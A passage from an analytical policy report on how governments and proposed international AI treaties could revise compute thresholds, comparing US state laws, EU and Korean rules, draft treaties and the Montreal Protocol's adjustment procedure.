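The effect of revising a compute threshold depends on what other tests the law uses. SB 1047's cost test would have limited the effect of lowering the threshold. In the three state laws, compute alone determines which models are covered, and the $500 million revenue test determines how much a developer has to do. If California lowered its threshold, small companies with newly covered models would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they would not need a full safety framework. False positives would therefore be less burdensome, so these states could reasonably set a lower threshold than a law with a single set of heavy duties.

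### Objections to giving an agency the power

Opponents of delegation in the United States argue that changing the threshold changes who has to obey the law. They say unelected officials could impose duties on dozens of companies, or exempt powerful ones, while legislators avoided the blame.

Supporters can reply that the legislature makes the political choice when it says what the threshold is for, and officials only work out the number. But SB 53's instruction to follow the frontier leaves a 25-fold range, which is a lot of discretion for an unelected body. A legislature could narrow the range by stating roughly how many models it wants to cover, or by setting a minimum and a maximum threshold and letting the agency choose within those limits.

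Courts may strike down broad grants of power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Executive Order 14110 was especially vulnerable to legal challenge because its reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about securing industrial production for national defence.

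An explicit power to change the threshold is much less vulnerable to these rulings. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a law can expressly let an agency define a term, within limits that judges enforce. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld the telecoms regulator's power to set the charges that fund billions of dollars in phone and internet subsidies, because Congress had given the regulator enough guidance.

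State courts apply their own constitutions, and New York's highest court has been strict with agencies that rely on general powers. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down health officials' limits on indoor smoking after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a law. A company could cite that case if the new office tried to replace the 10^26 threshold under its power to implement the RAISE Act. A clause specifying how to revise the threshold would be much safer.

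Congress couldn't copy the EU's procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. To overturn an agency's threshold, both houses would have to pass a measure and either get the president's signature or override a veto. A federal agency with this power would be harder to stop than the Commission, which either Parliament or the Council can block alone. This is a good reason to put limits on the threshold in the law itself.

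Agencies are more accountable than legislatures in one respect. An agency normally has to publish a draft regulation, respond to comments and defend its reasoning in court, while a legislature can leave an outdated threshold in place for years without giving a reason.

### One model under several laws

Suppose a company has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in all of these places. In January 2027, the model exceeds only the EU's threshold. The company must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it gets an exemption. It has no duties for this model under the three state laws or Korea's Article 32.

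Now suppose that governments revise their thresholds separately. The changes in this table are invented.

| From | Change | Thresholds the model exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | None | EU |
| April 2027 | South Korea lowers its threshold to 10^25 to match the EU | EU, South Korea |
| August 2027 | The EU raises its threshold to 10^26 to match the US states | South Korea |
| January 2028 | California lowers its threshold to 3 × 10^25 | South Korea, California |

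South Korea and the EU each tried to align with someone else and ended up swapping positions. The company has faced four different combinations of rules in a year, although its model hasn't changed. After each change, its duties also depend on more than the threshold. In South Korea, the company would have to judge whether the model meets the two other conditions. In the EU, it might keep its duties after August if the model still matched the most advanced ones. In California, it would owe no transparency report until it released a new or substantially modified version, but it would have to start reporting serious incidents involving the existing model. If its revenue was above $500 million, its safety framework would also have to cover the model.

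The company's compute total might also differ between jurisdictions. Suppose it used another 6 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic training data. The EU's recital counts these operations, so the EU total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the model would still exceed the threshold after August 2027. The state laws count the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but do not mention synthetic data, so the American total could remain at 5 × 10^25. The Korean total would depend on whether the ministry treats synthetic data as preprocessing.

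Changing the threshold could also affect customers that modify a model. Under the Korean draft, a company whose substantial modification takes a model over the threshold assumes all the duties. If the original training used 5 × 10^25 operations, a customer would have to use the same amount again to reach a threshold of 10^26. If South Korea chose 6 × 10^25 instead, a customer that added just over 10^25 could take on all the duties, while the original developer had none. BSA complains that such a customer could become responsible for assessing risks from training it had never seen.

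In the United States, the strictest state will tend to set the rule for all developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws already amount to a national standard, because developers release their models across the country. If so, any one of the three legislatures could tighten that standard by lowering its threshold, but all three would have to act to relax it. Raising the threshold to keep up with frontier models would therefore be slower than lowering it, unless Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one, as the Trump administration wants.

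Even if their thresholds differ, governments could avoid some of this confusion by counting training compute the same way, announcing changes several months ahead, and having them take effect on the same two dates each year.

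## Revising thresholds under a proposed AI treaty

No treaty in force appears to contain a compute threshold for AI, but researchers have drafted several that would. Most of these drafts would ban training above a certain number of operations, so an outdated threshold would be more serious than it is in the EU. If states couldn't agree on a new number, the ban would weaken every year as algorithms improved.

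### Who would revise the number

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 operations and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21. The states would at first revise these thresholds themselves, and would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Miotti expects both thresholds to fall as algorithms and prompting methods improve.

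The draft has no voting rule. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state that preferred a threshold of 10^24 could probably keep it after the others chose a lower one. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of its training compute. That ban would still apply if the threshold became outdated, but inspectors couldn't enforce it by counting operations.

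Miotti wants the states to negotiate an international agency that would take over adjusting the thresholds. The agency could even lift the Moratorium Threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in most or all fields). It would then be judging its own competence, which is a far more political question than how much algorithms have improved.

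Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a technical body overseen by the United States and China. They work at MIRI, the nonprofit that produced one of the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. An Executive Council, initially consisting of those two countries, would decide by consensus and appoint the technical body's Director-General.

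If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either country can restore the old threshold by withholding its approval.

The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, but under Article XIV it "may change" them, subject to a veto. Either the United States or China can stop a change under both readings, by staying silent if the Council has to approve each change, or by objecting openly if the Council has only a veto.

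Scher and colleagues see consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. However, requiring consensus also lets either country block a lower limit, and leaving a limit unchanged while algorithms improve has much the same effect as relaxing it. Other states can recommend amendments, which the Council is free to ignore, and can attend a review conference every three years.

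*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would regulate powerful models without banning them outright. National AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute. They would also audit models above the threshold, and governments would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. The recommendations include no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, though other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. A treaty would have to specify which of these organisations could take part in the decisions.

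Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals, whose thresholds vary widely. Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 operations and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold of 10^25, along with other tests such as whether a developer expects the model to outperform GPT-4. Robert Trager and co-authors suggest 10^24, with licences for developers and an international organisation that certifies states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

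In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when states should relax a treaty cap on training compute. One option is a council of AI safety experts that would meet regularly and have to approve any increase. This proposal comes closest to tying the cap to expert assessments, but Finke ultimately recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development.

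| Proposal | Who assesses | Who decides | How often | Expected direction | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | States, later an agency | The same | At least yearly | Down | Not specified; the old numbers would probably stay |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | Technical body, but the US and China can each block it | At any time | Mostly down | Old numbers stay; emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
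| Scholefield and colleagues | AI Safety Institutes | The same | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Finke's expert-council option | Expert council | States set the condition; the council's approval meets it | After regular meetings | Up | The cap stays |

### Why the number would mostly fall

The EU debate is mostly about raising the threshold because the AI Act singles out the most advanced models. A ban on dangerous models instead needs a compute threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability, and that threshold has to fall over time. If the ban works, the largest legal training runs also stop growing, which removes the main reason for raising the threshold.

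Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^23 after about two years and to 10^22 after about four. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall this far in about half the time. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. If those restrictions cut the growth of efficiency to 30% a year (an invented figure), a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset nearly nine years of gains.

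A threshold becomes harder to enforce as it falls. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) look for the point at which each enforcement method stops working. They think inspectors could still monitor known facilities and track new chips under a much lower threshold, though at greater cost. Finding hidden facilities becomes unworkable first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings.

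According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about three days. A hidden facility with 1,000 chips would need a month. If the threshold fell to 10^23, 100 chips could exceed it in a month.

Lowering the training threshold would also require changing the rules on hardware. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in unmonitored locations. Running at 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only six months to perform 10^23. The Director-General's emergency power sensibly covers the size of unmonitored clusters as well as the training thresholds.

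States might also want to raise the threshold one day. Scher and colleagues suggest doing so once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and misuse controls are strong. Raising the threshold exposes states to a new level of risk, whereas lowering it as algorithms improve preserves the level they accepted when they signed. A treaty could therefore let experts lower the threshold on their own but require the major states to agree before anyone raised it.

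### One cycle of an indexed threshold

An indexed threshold would change with experts' findings, without a new negotiation each time. None of these drafts describes a complete procedure, but their parts fit together. The figures in the following example are invented.

Twenty states ban training above 10^24 operations. They choose the best model that anyone can train with that much compute on the day they sign as the reference for dangerous capability. A year later, the cycle runs as follows:

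1. In January, developers report every training run above 10^22 operations to their governments, which pass the reports to an expert body and give it access to the finished models.
2. By the start of March, the experts have tested the models and converted the scores into compute. They find that developers now need about 4 × 10^23 operations to match the reference, with a plausible range of 2 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^23. Efficiency has grown 2.5-fold in a year.
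3. In April, the experts publish this finding and propose a number. It will apply from July to the following June, so they aim for the middle of that period, ten months after the tests. At the same rate of progress, the reference capability will then need about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, which they round to 2 × 10^23.
4. States have until the end of May to respond. Twelve support the proposal, five say nothing and three object, including one of the two leading AI powers.
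5. In July, the threshold changes or stays the same, depending on the treaty's decision rule.

| Decision rule | Threshold from July |
|---|---|
| Every state must approve | 10^24 for everyone |
| Both leading powers must approve | 10^24 for everyone |
| Two-thirds of the states that vote must approve | 2 × 10^23 for everyone |
| The new number applies unless a majority of states objects | 2 × 10^23 for everyone |
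| The new number applies, but not to states that object | 2 × 10^23 for 17 states, 10^24 for three |

If the old threshold stays in place, by the end of the following June a developer will be able to use more than eight times the compute needed for the reference capability. Exempting the states that object may be worse, because developers who want to build dangerous models could move to those states.

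The fourth rule resembles the EU's objection procedure and favours the experts most, because the five silent states count as accepting their number. A leading power might refuse to join a treaty on those terms. As a compromise, states could agree in advance that the threshold falls automatically, for example by half each year, unless they agree on another number. In the example, the threshold would fall to 5 × 10^23. That is still too high, but a state could no longer keep the old limit by blocking the experts' proposal.

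It also matters what states ask the experts. Finke considers asking a council how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the treaty. States might reject the answer because they weigh risks such as unemployment differently or are more or less cautious than the council. Finke's alternative is to ask whether researchers have solved specific technical problems that the states chose beforehand. The question in the example is narrower still because the experts estimate only how much compute a chosen capability requires. They would disagree about the number, but less of the disagreement would be about values.

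### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that states will accept binding changes to a numerical limit without ratifying each one. It limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties can use an "adjustment", which binds all of them, to change the limits on chemicals already covered. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

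Expert panels review the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years. The Protocol's secretariat must circulate any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting where the parties will consider it. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it has majority support among both the developing countries and the rest. It normally takes effect six months after the parties are formally notified of the decision.

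The original Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In June 1990, the parties adopted an adjustment requiring them to phase out these chemicals by 2000, and it took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting they adopted an amendment to cover more chemicals, but it didn't take effect until August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. Another adjustment in 1992 brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

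The 1987 voting rule gave the largest users extra influence by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. It would be hard to persuade China to accept a similar rule based on AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that attribute only about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, whereas American companies own enough to block almost any proposal. The later rule, which required separate majorities in two groups, would be a better model. An AI treaty could require a majority among the states with large computing capacity and another among the rest.

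*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper about international coordination on cooling the planet with reflective particles, attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its choice of measure. States limited chemicals they could count, so they did not have to argue about the thickness of the ozone layer. Training compute has the same advantage because it can also be counted.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs, a compute limit has to fall just to keep the protection it started with, because developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute. A tonne of a given CFC does about as much damage in one year as in another, so the parties to the Protocol tightened its limits to get better protection. Experts have to measure capability to decide how far a compute limit should fall, which leads to the kind of dispute that the Protocol avoided.

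The Protocol's timetable would also be too slow. If efficiency triples every year, it grows 81-fold in the four years between assessments. The two six-month waiting periods would put the threshold off by another factor of three, even if the parties decided immediately.

The politics of the Montreal Protocol were also easier than those of an AI treaty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries among the conditions that made the Protocol work. Companies that stopped making CFCs could sell substitutes, but a company that gives up training a more capable model has no obvious replacement and may lose its lead to a competitor.

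Cheating may also be harder to detect under an AI treaty than under the Montreal Protocol, and could do more harm. In 2018, scientists taking air samples found that someone was still producing a banned CFC, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China. The illegal production delayed the ozone layer's recovery but didn't undo it. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, and Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be catastrophic.

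### States bound by a number they did not choose

One objection to indexing is that a state could become subject to a limit it had voted against or never voted on. The Scher draft goes furthest in allowing this. If India or France joined, two other countries could later change the threshold for every company on its territory.

Defenders can reply that the state agreed to the procedure when it ratified the treaty, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. Scher and colleagues add that limiting the number of states that must approve a change lets the parties respond quickly. But a state's consent to a procedure means more when the state can foresee the possible results. A treaty could prevent experts from lowering the threshold more than fivefold in one year, or below a fixed minimum, without a new vote. If algorithms improved faster than that, the limit would lag behind the danger until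 the states acted. That delay seems acceptable, since few governments would give up control without any limits.

A right to leave the treaty also makes binding decisions easier to accept, but the proposals differ on how easy leaving should be. Miotti requires six months' notice. Finke suggests four, which is about how long developers took to build the fastest large AI data centre. Members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly acquired enough chips to compete with them. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Even after it left, other states could use force to stop it from developing superintelligence.

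Under those terms, a state that objected only to a new threshold would have little practical freedom to leave. Scher and colleagues accept this because one country's departure could start a race. Finke warns that states are less likely to join an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and more likely to violate it if they do join. Both concerns are reasonable. If leaving is nearly impossible, states outside the Council need some real power inside the treaty, such as elected seats or the ability to reject a new threshold by a large majority.

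Letting individual states opt out would solve the problem of consent, but one exempt country with enough chips could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. The international whaling convention, for example, lets a government avoid a new rule by objecting within a set period. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales.

The certification scheme of Trager and co-authors puts pressure on states without binding them. If the threshold were part of the certification standard, a state could refuse to lower it but would risk losing trade in AI products with certified states. This pressure would be more effective on a small country that depends on imported AI than on the United States or China.

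National law can be another obstacle. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties as enforceable American law. The court was concerned that Congress would otherwise have handed lawmaking power to an international body. That decision granted exemptions for a pesticide and was not an adjustment, but the same concern would apply to any number that foreign experts could change. Congress could address it by requiring an American agency to adopt each new compute threshold through its own regulations. The Clean Air Act already has a similar clause, which requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out of a chemical if the Protocol's schedule becomes stricter.

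### Models the experts cannot test

Experts can test only the models they know about. In the Scher draft, the technical body examines declared models trained with up to 10^24 operations, and any run above 10^22 may use only methods on an approved list. The tests would therefore measure how efficient the approved methods are. A secret project would probably use better methods and need less compute, so the threshold would be too high for the developers most likely to break the rules.

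The technical body would have some other evidence. Scher and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics, and relying on American and Chinese intelligence agencies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from security agreements, recommends a strong technical staff that could interpret model tests and interview experts to anticipate breakthroughs. The experts might learn from such evidence that a better method exists but not how much compute it saves, in which case they could add a safety margin. If they suspected that secret methods were three times as efficient as the approved ones, they would set the threshold at a third of the number their tests supported, which would also ban more harmless training.

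They could also look for more efficient methods themselves, in a secure laboratory. This would give them much better estimates but create the knowledge that the treaty is meant to suppress. Miotti's agency would study powerful AI systems, whereas Scher and colleagues would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI. An exception for a small team inside the technical body might be justified if the Council trusted its security.

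Even declared models raise problems of trust. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short United Nations science brief, points out that developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that compute is more promising to check. A government could accept the body's count of operations and still dispute its capability tests. In the Scher draft, the United States and China receive all the body's information, but each needs the owner's permission to examine a model that the other has trained, so neither could repeat a disputed test on its own. The body could let American and Chinese specialists run such tests together at its own facilities, which would keep the models on site.

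### Pressure on the experts

Once a finding can change a legal limit, companies and governments have a strong reason to influence the finding. Finke expects companies that want to resume development to work towards meeting the formal condition, whether or not doing so serves its purpose. Others may try to keep the limits in place after AI has become safe. A company that wanted a higher threshold could fund research that finds algorithms are improving slowly. A government that had fallen behind could argue for a lower threshold to hold back its rivals.

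Under the Scher draft, neither the United States nor China could dismiss the Director-General alone if dismissal requires consensus, as other Council decisions do. But the four-year term can be renewed once, only if both countries agree, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would have to avoid offending either of them in the third or fourth year. A single term of six or seven years would remove this problem. Council members could also use the budget to put pressure on the Director-General, since they adopt it and pay for it. They could limit this pressure by agreeing on funding for several years at a time.

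The experts could protect themselves by publishing their methods, the full range of their estimates and any dissenting views before the states respond. Anyone who wanted to change the result would then have to explain which test or assumption was wrong. Two teams could also analyze the same data separately. If one reached 2 × 10^23 and the other 10^24, the states would learn that the evidence was weak before they argued about the decision.

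The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could play a role like that of the Montreal Protocol's assessment panels. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a meeting of all 193 UN member states in Geneva, informed by the panel's first report. Many smaller states would probably trust the panel more than a body run by two superpowers. But it would need people with access to unreleased models and the technical skill to test them, and the companies and governments that hold them may not want to share them with a UN panel.

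### Evasion between revisions

A predictable reduction gives developers a reason to train early. In the hypothetical cycle, a company that read the April proposal could start a run of 9 × 10^23 operations in May and finish before the limit fell to 2 × 10^23 in July. The thresholds in the Scher draft restrict training, so the company could probably keep using the model.

Miotti's draft removes that advantage because it also bans possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold. Every reduction in that threshold would outlaw previously legal models. Governments would come under pressure to block reductions that made their own companies delete valuable products. Scher and colleagues accept that states can't stop people from using models that developers have already released, which is why their draft limits further training of old models.

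It would be better to apply the proposed threshold provisionally from the day the experts publish it. Developers then couldn't start a run above 2 × 10^23 in April, and the limit would end if the states later rejected the proposal. The Director-General's emergency power could impose such a limit for only 30 days, less than the objection period in the example. The treaty would need a longer provisional period, perhaps with compensation for developers if the states rejected the threshold.

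Developers could also divide their training into smaller runs. Scher and colleagues limit further training to 10^23 operations per run, but their definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 operations would total 9 × 10^23, though each would be under the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, since each is above 10^22, but a cumulative limit for each model would be clearer.

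The way a treaty counts operations can create another loophole. Miotti's definition covers 32-bit operations, but developers now do much of their training with shorter 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the definition might exclude most of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting the total in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If developers switch to another format or a different kind of chip, the experts will need the power to update the counting rule as well as the threshold.
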